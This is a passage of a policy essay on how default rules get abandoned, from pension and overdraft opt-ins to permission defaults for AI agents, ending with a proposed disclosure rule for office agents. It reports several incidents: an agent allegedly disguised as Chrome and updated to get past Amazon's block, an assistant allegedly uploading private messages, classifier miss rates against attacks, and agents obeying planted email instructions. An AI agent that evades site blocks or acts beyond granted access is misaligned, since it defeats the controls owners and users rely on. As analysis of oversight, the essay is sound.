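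Confusion can also keep people in a default they want to leave. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University watched well-educated internet users try to turn off online tracking. None turned off as much as they wanted, but most believed they had.

Without these causes, defaults have little effect. Willis describes an experiment in which the default made little or no difference to what people chose. Leaving it was free, easy and obvious, and the subjects had to decide on the spot and had no reason to read the default as a recommendation. A company that controls how customers leave a default can therefore strongly influence whether they keep it. When American telephone companies asked customers to sign up for a wire-maintenance plan, 44 percent did, but over 80 percent bought it when the companies included it unless customers cancelled.

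### Automatic enrollment in pensions

The most famous evidence comes from American workplace pensions. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied a large company that had started enrolling new employees automatically unless they declined, with a contribution of 3 percent of pay. Participation among new employees was 48 percentage points higher than among earlier recruits, who had to sign up. Many employees also kept the contribution rate and investment fund the company had chosen for them.

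Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for research of this kind, but the results varied widely between studies. Defaults had larger effects when people saw them as a recommendation or felt that they already owned the default option.

Averages like this are probably too high, because journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected for this bias in a later collection of research on nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. The collection mixed defaults with reminders, labels and other techniques, so the corrected average is a poor estimate of the effect of defaults alone. Publication bias is also unlikely to explain a 48-percentage-point jump in one company's own records.

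Even with pensions, many employees switch away from the default, especially over time. *Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2020) reports that about 60 percent of employees switched away from the traditional default of no contribution, and a similar share switched away from the 3 percent default.

Willis points out that hardly anyone opposes automatic enrollment. The employer, the pension provider and most employees benefit when more people join, so no company spends money persuading employees to opt out.

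### The American overdraft rule

American banks used to let customers overdraw their accounts at cash machines and with debit cards, and charge them a fee for it. At banks that a federal regulator studied in 2006, the median debit-card overdraft was about $20 and the median fee was $27. A customer who repaid within a week was in effect borrowing at an annual rate of over 7,000 percent. Three-quarters of customers never overdrew. The 14 percent who overdrew at least five times a year paid over 90 percent of all overdraft fees, and were disproportionately low-income or members of minorities.

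In 2010, a Federal Reserve rule stopped banks from charging for these overdrafts unless the customer had signed up for coverage. If the customer hadn't signed up, the bank would decline the transaction at no charge. The rule left out checks and scheduled payments such as rent, because customers generally wanted banks to cover those. The Federal Reserve cited the pension research and expected most people to stay with the default.

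Customers seemed to want the default too. In a 2012 survey, over 75 percent of people who had overdrawn in the previous year said they would rather have a debit-card purchase declined than pay a $35 fee. Yet the figures Willis collected show that many of them signed up for coverage.

| Bank and customers | Share who signed up |
|---|---|
| One large bank, November 2010: ten or more overdrafts a year | 53% |
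| Same bank: four to nine overdrafts a year | 41% |
| Same bank: fewer than four overdrafts a year | 21% |
| Group of large banks, end of 2010: all accounts | 15% |
| Same group: more than ten overdrafts in the first half of 2010 | 45% |
| Some large banks, 2012: new accounts | Over 50% |
| Community banks that offered coverage: all accounts | 60% |

The customers most likely to opt out of the default were those the Federal Reserve most wanted to protect. The average overdraft fee also rose, to between $30 and $35 by 2011. According to one estimate, banks' total revenue from these fees fell by less than 15 percent.

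### How banks moved their customers

The Federal Reserve had expected banks to resist, so its rule required customers to actively sign up after receiving a separate notice about the fees. Banks also had to offer the same account terms to customers who did not sign up. Willis describes how banks got around these protections, mostly without breaking the rule.

Banks made it very easy to sign up for coverage. They sent existing customers stamped cards with a box to tick, put a button on the cash-machine screen, and stationed staff beside the machines. New customers had to tick a box to either accept or decline coverage, so they could not simply do nothing. Some banks also blocked online banking until the customer clicked "yes" or "no".

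Refusing was harder because the offers kept coming by post, email and on screen. Almost half of the people who said they had signed up did so at least partly to stop the marketing. Some banks broke the requirement for equal terms by giving customers with coverage until the end of the day to deposit money to cover a purchase.

The rule let banks collect consent before it took effect, so they could present coverage as something the customer already had and was about to lose. One bank employee said that "people are scared of change so they'll opt in".

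Banks also benefited from customers' confusion and sometimes added to it. Nearly two-thirds of those who had signed up for overdraft coverage did so partly to avoid bouncing checks, which the rule did not affect. Sixty percent wanted to avoid a fee for declined debit-card purchases, but no such fee existed. In 2012, over half of the people who had paid an overdraft fee covered by the rule did not believe they had agreed to coverage.

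Banks focused on the customers who would pay the most. They telephoned frequent overdrafters at home or approached them in branches, and at least one bank offered employees a bonus for signing up people who had used overdrafts before.

From this and other cases, Willis identifies four conditions under which defaults slip:

1. A company has a strong reason to oppose the default.
2. That company has access to the people it covers.
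3. Those people find the choice confusing.
4. They are unsure what they want.

Confusion and uncertainty are also among the main reasons people stay with a pension default. They help whoever controls the process, so they make people more likely to keep a default that companies like and less likely to keep one that companies oppose.

### Whether the overdraft rule helped anyway

*Making Consumer Finance Work* (Sarin, 2019) reached a more favorable conclusion about overdraft reform, finding that the reforms had made consumers better off. The paper used weekly data on checking-account fees from 58,000 bank branches and quarterly reports from 4,800 bank holding companies. Sarin argues that many people don't notice hidden prices such as overdraft fees, and that well-designed regulation can correct this.

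Willis and Sarin can both be right. Willis judged the rule by its main aim, keeping frequent overdrafters in the default, while Sarin looked at the welfare of consumers as a whole. In the group of large banks, almost half of the heaviest users had signed up by the end of 2010, but the default still kept the other 55 percent from running up fees on card purchases.

An information-forcing restriction is less useful when only some customers keep it. If a developer could persuade its most valuable customers to lift the restriction, it would recover most of its lost revenue. The remaining customers would be safer, but the revenue still lost might be too small to make disclosure worthwhile for the developer.

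### Leaving a default without learning anything

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar distinguish two costs of opting out of a default. The *mechanical cost* is the effort of making the change, such as filling in a form. The *information cost* is the effort of finding out whether the change is a good idea. For a pension, filling in the form takes minutes, but deciding well requires forecasting lifetime income and spending.

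Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that a high information cost may only stop people from learning about the default, and that they may then opt out on a guess. They call this *uninformed opt-out*. Many scholars had assumed that both costs make people keep the default.

In an example with invented numbers, a manager can let the office agent send mail. The manager thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the agent is reliable, which would make the permission worth 10 to the firm, and a 20 percent chance that its mistakes would cost the firm 30. On average, the permission is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, before the cost of changing the setting. The manager can also investigate first and lift the restriction only if the agent proves reliable.

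| Mechanical cost | Information cost | Value of keeping the restriction | Value of lifting it without investigating | Value of investigating first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | −1 | −2.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4.2 |

In the first row, the manager lifts the restriction without learning anything about the agent. Extra steps that raise the mechanical cost to 3 would keep the restriction in place, but the manager would still learn nothing. When the information cost falls to 3, the manager investigates, and an unreliable agent stays restricted.

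A developer's disclosure would lower the information cost in this way, and the law can make that disclosure a condition of a valid exit.

Marketing can also lead people to opt out uninformed. In the first row, the manager lifts the restriction only if they think the agent is more than 77.5 percent likely to be reliable. A good sales presentation could raise a manager's estimate from 70 percent to above that threshold without revealing any test results.

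### Permissions on phones

People have faced similar choices about phone apps for years. Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues (2012) found that only 17 percent of users paid attention to the list. In their survey, 3 percent of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

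Apple's App Tracking Transparency, introduced in April 2021, had more effect. It requires iPhone apps to ask before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Estimates of the agreement rate depend on the apps and users included. A year after the launch, the analytics company Flurry reported that about a quarter of users worldwide agreed, while the advertising measurement company AppsFlyer reported rates closer to half. By either estimate, a large share of users refused, although advertisers and many app companies strongly opposed the change.

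The banks designed their own sign-up forms, but Apple controls the prompt that asks for permission to track. It also forbids apps from rewarding users who agree or withholding features from those who refuse. An app can still explain why it wants permission, but it has far fewer ways to wear people down. This is an argument for letting an operating system or another outside platform control the request to lift an AI agent's restrictions.

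### How people respond to agents' requests

Most data on agents come from programmers, whose coding agents ask for permission to run commands and change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

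Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers carry out coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked only 13.6 percent of these commands, with a rate of about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic alternative to permission prompts.

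Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have either used a mode that bypasses permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article that summarizes earlier Anthropic research, reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically about 20 percent of the time, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them are supervising it differently.

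Surveys by outside researchers support much of this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, and 21 percent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because these habits were self-reported.

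In the same survey, 59 percent said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. The overdraft case gives reason to doubt such statements, because many people who disliked overdraft fees agreed to them anyway. An office agent can hardly do its job without email, so workers who object may have to allow access.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 programmers in August and September 2026. Of these, 64 percent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36 percent for connecting to the internet or outside services. The respondents were volunteers and not a representative sample.

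Programmers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote were about as likely as other programmers to often approve some type of action without close review. The shares were 61 percent and 67 percent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Respondents who worked on safety-critical systems were less careful than other respondents about six of the seven types of action.

Of the respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. This result is discouraging for a scheme that relies on users to act on what developers disclose, because a general warning that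 agents sometimes leak files might not change what users do.

More specific information may work better. Programmers who inspected *diffs*, which show line by line what an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. The survey can't show that the diffs made them more careful, but it suggests that showing users the error rate for an action when they are asked to approve it would be more useful than publishing a long safety document elsewhere.

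People do change defaults when they know what they want. Only 27 percent of the programmers usually kept their tool's default AI model, while 73 percent matched the model to the difficulty of the task. They can see when a model is slow, expensive or bad at a task, but they may never notice the harm from a carelessly granted permission.

### When the developer changes the default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. Software now checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. It caught 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review, 2.4 percent of those with automatic approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3 percent of those with manual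 approval.

The change may well have made users safer, but it also shows that people's tendency to keep a default matters little when the developer controls that default. The developer switched users who had never chosen a setting to automatic approval, and asked some who had chosen a different setting whether they wanted to switch.

If software approves most actions automatically, buyers also need the disclosure to cover how often it lets dangerous ones through. Anthropic published such a figure without being legally required to. In tests, the software initially missed 12 percent of attacks designed to defeat it, then 7 percent after improvements.

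### Consumers and business deployers

All four of Willis's conditions hold for consumers who use AI agents. The developer can usually charge more for an agent that does more. It has better access to its customers than the banks had, because it designs the screen they work on and can ask again for permission whenever the agent reaches a blocked action. The choice is confusing, since users who let an agent use a mail tool can't tell much about which messages it will send. Many people also don't know whether they want an agent to send mail until they have tried one. Consumers will therefore probably opt out of a restriction that they can lift with a click.

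The developer has the same reason to oppose a restrictive default for business customers, but it may have less access to the people who use the agent. An administrator can set permissions for a whole company or turn off Claude Code's automatic approval, leaving employees no choice. When Anthropic changed the default for its individual and Team plans, it left automatic approval optional for Enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review it.

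Central control can also be used to loosen permissions. Garner Health, an American company, used the same kind of setting to make automatic approval the default for all 550 of its employees. A developer that persuades one administrator can change the default for an entire workforce, whereas a bank had to persuade its customers one at a time.

Confusion is a smaller problem for businesses with security staff, who can test an agent and demand documents from the developer. But those staff still need information about the agent, and the 2025 AI Agent Index found the most gaps in information for enterprise products. A small firm without security staff is in much the same position as a consumer.

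Businesses are also more likely to know what they want. A law firm may already require a lawyer to read every letter before it goes out, and a sales pitch is unlikely to change that. But a firm trying its first agent has no such rule, and may learn what it wants only by using the agent with its default settings.

Fear of raising suspicion is another reason businesses keep defaults. Omri Ben-Shahar and John Pottow argued in *On the Stickiness of Default Rules* (2006) that firms often keep a standard term even when a better one would cost almost nothing to write, because an unfamiliar proposal makes the other side suspicious. If contracts for office agents normally barred the agents from sending email until the developer disclosed its test results, a developer that asked to remove the clause would invite questions about what it was hiding.

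That suspicion discourages businesses from departing from whichever term is customary. If most developers put a waiver in their standard contracts, a deployer that refused to sign it might seem difficult or likely to sue. The restriction is therefore more likely to hold between businesses if it becomes part of standard contracts before waivers do.

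## Leaving the default without disclosing, and the rules that govern exit

Willis notes that lawmakers want the parties to leave a penalty default. A restriction on the office agent fails if the developer can lift it freely, because nobody learns anything. It also fails if every way of lifting it is expensive, because then an honest developer will leave it in place too. In Schwartz and Scott's condition for leaving a default, the cost of arranging a different contract always counts against leaving, so a law that raises this cost for everyone also discourages the exits that lawmakers want.

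Disclosure therefore has to be the easiest way to leave the default, but many ordinary consumer protections make leaving harder with or without disclosure. Willis considers several measures for making defaults stick, including requiring people to spend time in the default before leaving it and delaying the benefits of opting out. A 30-day wait might stop a firm from hastily unlocking its office agent, but it would burden a developer that had published its error rates as much as one that had published nothing.

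### Exits that reveal nothing

The simplest way to leave the default is a clause in the developer's standard terms in which the customer authorizes the agent to send messages. The customer accepts it along with the price and the support hours. The developer's lawyers write the clause once for all customers, so it costs almost nothing per sale. With one-click approval, the user instead consents when the agent is about to send a message. Users approve nearly all such prompts and learn nothing about error rates by clicking, even though this looks more like a decision than accepting standard terms.

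Lawyers who advise agent developers recommend keeping better records of consent. In *Building Responsible AI Agents*, Melcher, Culp and Harned suggest that an agent pause when a website presents its terms of service and ask the user to approve them, or at least log the terms it accepted and show them to the user afterwards. These records help establish who agreed to what, but they don't tell the user how the agent behaves, and a notice shown after the agent accepts the terms can't affect that choice.

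Vague disclosure is harder to deal with because it can be entirely true. "Messages written by AI may contain errors" fits every agent on the market. Suppose 80 percent of office agents are reliable, and that a share a of their developers could truthfully make a certain statement, along with a share b of the developers of unreliable agents. If everyone who can make the statement does so, a deployer who reads it should put the chance that the agent is reliable at

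0.8a / (0.8a + 0.2b).

Every developer can sign the warning about errors, so a and b are both 1 and the chance stays at 80 percent. The same is true of a long safety document that contains only statements every developer could sign. A specific statement about misdirected mail might be one that 90 percent of the reliable group could make but only 20 percent of the unreliable group. The chance then rises to 95 percent for an agent whose developer makes the statement and falls to 33 percent for one whose developer does not.

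A developer can also pass the decision to the deployer by selling the agent with sending switched off and putting the switch in the deployer's administration panel. If the law requires disclosure from whoever lifts the restriction, the duty then falls on the deployer, which has never seen the test results and can truthfully report that it has nothing to disclose.

The firm can instead let the agent work under a clerk's login. The mail system then registers the agent's activity as the clerk's, and the people who receive the letters see only the clerk's name. A restriction written for "accounts belonging to AI agents" does not apply, because the account belongs to the clerk.

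Finally, the firm can buy its agent from a provider that the rule doesn't cover, perhaps in another country. This exit is awkward for lawmakers because the developers that complied lose customers.

### Amazon and Perplexity

A dispute over Perplexity's Comet browser has already tested the argument that an agent may act under its user's credentials. Comet's assistant can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's account, and Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves. In a cease-and-desist letter of October 31, Amazon (2025) alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as Google Chrome and had refused to make the agent act transparently. Amazon also alleged that Perplexity had released a new version within 24 hours to get around a block Amazon set up in August.

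Perplexity publicly accused Amazon of "litigious bullying" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). According to Search Engine Journal, it mainly argued that Comet acts for users who have given it access to their accounts, and that an agent inherits its user's permissions. If so, Amazon cannot admit or refuse Comet separately from the user.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. In the complaint, which Educated Guesswork quotes, Amazon argued that it needs agents to identify themselves so that it can make sure they pose no risk to customers. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. On that view, the seller's consent is decisive. Perplexity compared its assistant to the Safari browser filling in an address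 at checkout, which implies that the shopper's consent is enough.

In March 2026, district court judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon, finding strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. Precedent seemed to support her decision. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users shared their passwords with that third party.

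But the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold that month and threw it out on August 4. The hacking law punishes whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorization, and the judges held that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Comet works, which the judges relied on. The browser runs on the user's machine and loads Amazon's pages. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back. On the record before the court, Perplexity's servers never connected to Amazon's.

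The judges kept the ruling narrow, saying they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and a footnote preserved Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. *Permissionless* (Law What's Next, December 2025) had predicted that a win for the inherited-permissions argument would make every term that separates human from automated access unenforceable, a result the footnote avoids.

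Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents (MLex, 2026). The appeals court left its ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Back in the district court, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At about the same time, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Meta had said at Muse's launch that it cannot see passwords.

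Amazon's demand looks like an information-forcing rule, since it withholds access from agents that don't disclose what they are. Disclosing this takes very little effort, but Amazon never promised to admit agents that do. In August 2025 it had asked bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to stay away, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*, and it has its own shopping assistant to protect. A developer that expects its agent to be turned away once identified has a strong reason to disguise it. Amazon may be entitled to exclude agents from its store, but a rule meant to make developers disclose information has to offer them something in return.

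Relying on contract law creates another difficulty, because Amazon's terms of service bind its customers, who know less about Comet than anyone else in the dispute. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users. He also sees the case for Amazon, which had made its wishes clear and needs some power to keep out hostile traffic. Still, threatening shoppers with contract claims does little to make Perplexity reveal anything. For the office agent, the law would do better to place the duty directly on the developer and define the restricted activity by what the agent does, whichever account it uses.

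### Ayres's theory of altering rules

The clause, the click and the borrowed login all raise the question of what counts as leaving a default. Ayres (2012), in *Regulating Opt-Out*, argued that contract theorists had studied how to set defaults but neglected this question. He used the term *altering rules* for the rules that set the necessary and sufficient conditions for displacing a default.

Ayres gives two broad reasons for lawmakers to make a default harder to leave than it could be. First, people may leave by mistake, or without understanding what they have agreed to. An altering rule can reduce such errors by requiring clear words or by making people think before they choose. Ayres also discusses "train-and-test" rules and reversible choices. Second, a more demanding rule can slow down exits that harm the person leaving or somebody outside the contract. Both reasons apply to the office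 agent, since the deployer may not understand what it is unlocking and a supplier may receive the mistaken order.

A third kind of altering rule suits the office agent best. Ayres proposes "altering penalties", which penalize parties who leave a default by a disfavored method, to steer them towards a better one. Unlike speed bumps, which slow everyone down, an altering penalty can penalize a bare waiver while leaving disclosure easy.

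Such penalties are more necessary for software than in contract law. A court can refuse to recognize a defective waiver years after the parties signed it, and the default then governs their dispute as if they had never tried to leave it. But if the developer unlocks the office agent with a defective waiver, the agent still sends the mail. Declaring the waiver void can't undo that, so the law also has to penalize the use of the waiver.

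### Klass's objection

Klass (2012), in *Interpretation and Construction in Altering Rules*, accepted that contract law needs a theory of altering rules but thought Ayres had covered only one kind. Ayres often took design ideas from Microsoft's guidelines for software menus and dialog boxes. A dialog box shows the user which button produces which result. Klass calls such altering rules *juristic*, because they specify how parties can get the legal result they want. The purest examples are formalities, such as writing "L.S." on a document in place of a seal. The letters have no ordinary use, so a court can be confident that whoever wrote them wanted the legal effect.

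Klass thinks Ayres neglected *hermeneutic* rules, which make the legal result depend on what the parties' words and conduct meant in ordinary life. In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921), a builder installed the wrong brand of pipe in a country house, and the owner refused to make the final payment. The New York court said that the parties could have made payment depend on perfect performance by saying so clearly. Since they had not, it considered the purpose of the pipe clause and how harsh it would be to enforce it strictly. Ayres suggested that the court should have added a footnote with wording that would suffice. Klass replied that no footnote could replace the wider inquiry, because a court that cares about what people actually agreed cannot reduce that question to a list of set phrases.

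Ordinary language can also turn into a formality. For centuries, the standard Lloyd's marine insurance policy listed "Men-of-War, Fire, Enemies, Pirates, Rovers, Thieves" and many other perils. In 1914 Douglas Owen wrote that a new contract in those words would pass for the work of a lunatic. But nobody dared to change them, because courts had settled what almost every phrase meant and insurance experts knew those meanings. Klass warns that the party who didn't draft a contract may not realize that its words have acquired a special legal meaning.

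The same could happen to safety disclosures. Once a regulator accepts one developer's paragraph about misdirected mail, competitors will copy it. Developers will understand it as the text that unlocks sending, but deployers will read it as a description of the product. A purely juristic rule encourages such copying. Under a purely hermeneutic rule, an official would decide whether a disclosure was informative in all the circumstances. That would catch the copied paragraph, but an honest developer could not tell in advance whether its own disclosure was good enough. Klass points out that many rules mix the two. With a promise under seal, for example, the seal makes the promise binding, and a court reads the document to find out what was promised.

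Ayres argued that accepting many ways of leaving a default saves people from having to learn the one correct procedure. Klass objects that this helps the party drafting the contract but burdens the party reading it, who must recognize every form of exit. For the office agent, the reader is the deployer, which is a good reason to accept only one form.

Klass also sees a use for costly exits, which let sophisticated and motivated parties leave a default while others keep its protection. Such exits suit a rule meant to protect the inexperienced but work badly for forcing disclosure, because a large developer with a poor agent can afford a high flat fee, while a small developer with an excellent agent may be unable to.

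### An altering rule for the office agent

A rule that draws on both writers could have six parts:

1. *Scope.* The restriction covers any message whose text or recipient the agent chose, unless a person opens the finished message and sends it. It applies whichever account the agent uses and wherever the developer has its offices, so long as the deployer operates in the jurisdiction.
2. *Content.* The developer reports how many of a standard set of 50,000 test emails the agent sent to the wrong person and how often it obeyed instructions planted in incoming mail. It includes every test run, names the version and safeguards tested, and lists any commission it earns from sellers.
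3. *Recipient.* The developer files the report with a regulator, which publishes it. The deployer gets a one-page summary before it can turn sending on.
4. *Form.* The figures go into fixed fields on a standard form. No contract term or click can replace the form, and a complete filing lifts the restriction at once.
5. *Expiry.* The filing lapses after a year, or sooner if the developer changes the underlying model, connects the agent to a new kind of data or removes a safeguard.
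6. *Consequences.* A boilerplate filing leaves the restriction in place. A developer that files a false report loses the permission for a year and pays a fine. A developer that lets the agent send mail without a valid filing pays for any loss the mail causes to outsiders, whether or not it was careless.

| Part | Exit it closes | Cost to an honest developer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Borrowed logins, one-click approval, moving abroad | Must file even for cautious products that ask before each message |
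| Content | Vague disclosure | Pays for the tests and exposes its commissions |
| Recipient | Passing the choice to a deployer that knows nothing | Competitors can read the figures |
| Form | Blanket consent in standard terms | Cannot use a simpler arrangement with a customer it knows well |
| Expiry | Relying on an old report for a changed product | Repeats the tests |
| Consequences | Lying, or ignoring the rule | Bears some risk from innocent mistakes |

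Together, the form and the content requirement use both of Klass's kinds of rule. An official can check in minutes whether the fields are complete, and the developer knows in advance what a complete form requires. Only the free-text parts, such as the description of safeguards, need interpretation. A simple test would be to put a competitor's name at the top of the description. If it would be just as true of any product on the market, the developer has to rewrite it. The test should not apply to the figures, because the developer of an average agent can accurately report the same error rate as its rivals.

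Automatically lifting the restriction when a developer files a report avoids the problem with Amazon's rule, because even an unflattering report gets the restriction lifted. A regulator that also wanted to keep error-prone agents from sending mail would have to set a maximum error rate, and some developers would then go back to hiding their agents' error rates.

Expiry can become the most expensive part. The safer developer in the earlier example gained 45 by disclosing, after spending 15 to prepare its report. If that gain is for one year and the developer changes the underlying model twice in that time, it files three times and gains only 15. If every monthly update required a new filing, the filings would cost 180, which is more than the permission is worth. The developer would then either stay restricted or stop updating the agent, even with fixes that make it safer. The draft therefore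 lists the changes that require a new filing, but a developer can avoid filing by describing a major change as a minor one.

If the developer had to pay a large fixed sum to any deployer whose agent lacked a valid filing, a deployer that noticed the problem would have a reason to keep quiet and collect later. The draft therefore sends compensation to injured outsiders and fines to the regulator. Honest developers also need a chance to correct mistakes, so they could avoid the penalty by reporting an error before anyone else does, but not by replacing a false figure after a journalist has found it.

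The scope clause is the weakest part of the draft. It is meant to distinguish a clerk who reads a letter and sends it from a clerk who clicks "approve" on forty letters in a row. A developer could get around it by making each letter open for a second before the clerk clicks. The law could require evidence of real review, such as a minimum time on screen, but that would slow careful clerks without making careless ones read.

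The regulator cannot easily punish a foreign developer with no local assets, but it can fine the local firm that uses an unregistered agent, which gives the firm a reason to check the public register before buying. Firms that build their own agents would count as developers and have to file. This closes a loophole, but a ten-person company that connects a model to its own mailbox would face the same 50,000-email test as a company selling to thousands of customers. A shared test service or a smaller sample would reduce the burden, though a smaller sample would miss more rare mistakes.

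## Restrictive defaults already applied to AI agents

In the second half of 2026, Apple and Cloudflare both announced restrictive defaults for AI agents or similar software. For each default, the questions are whom it burdens, what lifts it, and what anyone learns when it is lifted.

### Apple's Full Disk Access

Full Disk Access is a Mac permission that lets an app read almost everything on the computer, including mail, messages and browsing history. Apple says it exists for backup apps, but many other apps request it.

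Jason Aten reported in *Inc.* that Meta's assistant, Muse, had read and uploaded his private messages without permission. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) describes the confusing dispute that followed. Meta said Muse can reach messages only if the user grants Full Disk Access and switches on a separate connector. Aten said he had refused the connector and later found it switched on. The developer Jeff Johnson tried to reproduce the events and concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. If so, Aten overrode Apple's default without realizing what he was giving up.

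On October 2, Apple told developers that some of them were exposing everything on users' systems without the users' full knowledge, and that the risks would grow as AI agents became more autonomous. It promised controls that would let people grant this access only through "very explicit user action". The promised controls left the work of granting access to users, as did the controls that followed.

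Apple released those controls on November 16 in a test version of macOS 27.3. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the steps. The default button is now "Choose Folders", which limits the app to the folders the user picks. To grant full access, the user clicks "Bypass System Protections", then a red button for each type of data, then the button that turns access on. The user must then enter a password and confirm once more.

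Apple also split a second permission, which had let an app send email, record the screen and control any other app. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) reports that users can now let an automation tool control Mail but not Messages, for example. These narrower permissions should reduce the damage a bad agent can do, whether or not anyone learns anything about the agent.

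In Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's terms, the extra clicks raise the mechanical cost of leaving the default but barely change the information cost. The warnings list the data that any app with this access could read, but a user still can't tell what a particular app does with it. Developers can't explain this in Apple's dialogs. Tsai points out that an app can't even specify to the system which folders it needs. On its support page, Apple suggests that unsure users contact the developer.

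A customer who sees a row of red buttons will probably want an explanation, so developers have some reason to provide one. One commentator whom Tsai quotes expects Apple to add a purpose string, a short statement of why an app wants access. That would help only a little, because a string such as "To answer questions about your messages" is equally true of an agent that processes messages on the Mac and one that uploads them all to a server.

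Apple itself may learn more from some developers. Those who make backup or assistive apps can ask it for an entitlement, a special authorization that lets them offer new users the same experience as before. Most AI agents don't fall into either category. Permissions that users granted before the change also remain valid, so a developer that already has access to many people's files is under no new pressure to explain what it does with them.

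### Cloudflare's abandoned default for agents

Cloudflare handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, so its defaults can affect agents across much of the web. On July 1, it announced that from September 15, new sites would block AI agents on pages with ads unless the owner chose otherwise. TinyFish, a company that blogs about web agents, reported that the plan also covered existing free customers who had not changed their settings.

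Cloudflare's announcement, *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker, 2026), defines an agent as automated behavior acting on a person's behalf, usually in real time. This includes a chatbot that fetches a page to answer a question and a model that drives someone's browser. Lee and Becker reasoned that an ad suggests the owner wanted a person to see the page.

Cloudflare changed the plan before it took effect. On August 21, Lee announced in *Say it once* that new customers would start with no blocks, except that those who said they earned money from ads would refuse AI training by default. The revised defaults do not block agents. Site owners can still block them, either everywhere or only on pages with ads.

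The original default would have led to little disclosure anyway. It would have blocked developers' agents from many pages, but developers could not have lifted the block by disclosing anything. Only the site owner could lift it, by changing a setting, and could do so without asking the developer anything.

*Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 17 percent of Cloudflare sites block AI training and under 1 percent block search. Neither figure covers agents or shows how many site owners changed the default.

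### What Cloudflare asks bot operators to disclose

Cloudflare does ask for information elsewhere in its system. It keeps a directory of "Verified" bots, which includes agents, and by default it blocks bots that are not in it. To join, an operator has to represent itself honestly and not abuse the access it gets. Cloudflare's *BotBase for Operators* (2026) introduced a way for operators to submit their bots and declare how they use content. The declared use falls into one of three levels:

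- *Immediate*: the bot interacts with the page but stores nothing.
- *Reference*: it indexes the page, quotes excerpts and links back.
- *Full*: it summarizes and reproduces the content.

In July, bots in the last group could not be Verified. Verification makes a bot eligible for admission, but a site owner who blocks agents still blocks Verified agents.

Cloudflare can check some of verified bots' behavior using its own traffic. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced a system that keeps testing whether these bots respect robots.txt and a site's requests to slow down. It is harder to check what an operator does with a page after its bot has fetched it.

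Agents that drive a user's own browser are a weak point for restrictive defaults. They can look much like the user, so their developers can often skip verification and still get access. In the earlier model, evasion is a small burden for these developers (w is low), and they will disclose only if disclosure is an even smaller one. A search engine's crawler is much harder to pass off as a person because it visits huge numbers of pages for its own company.

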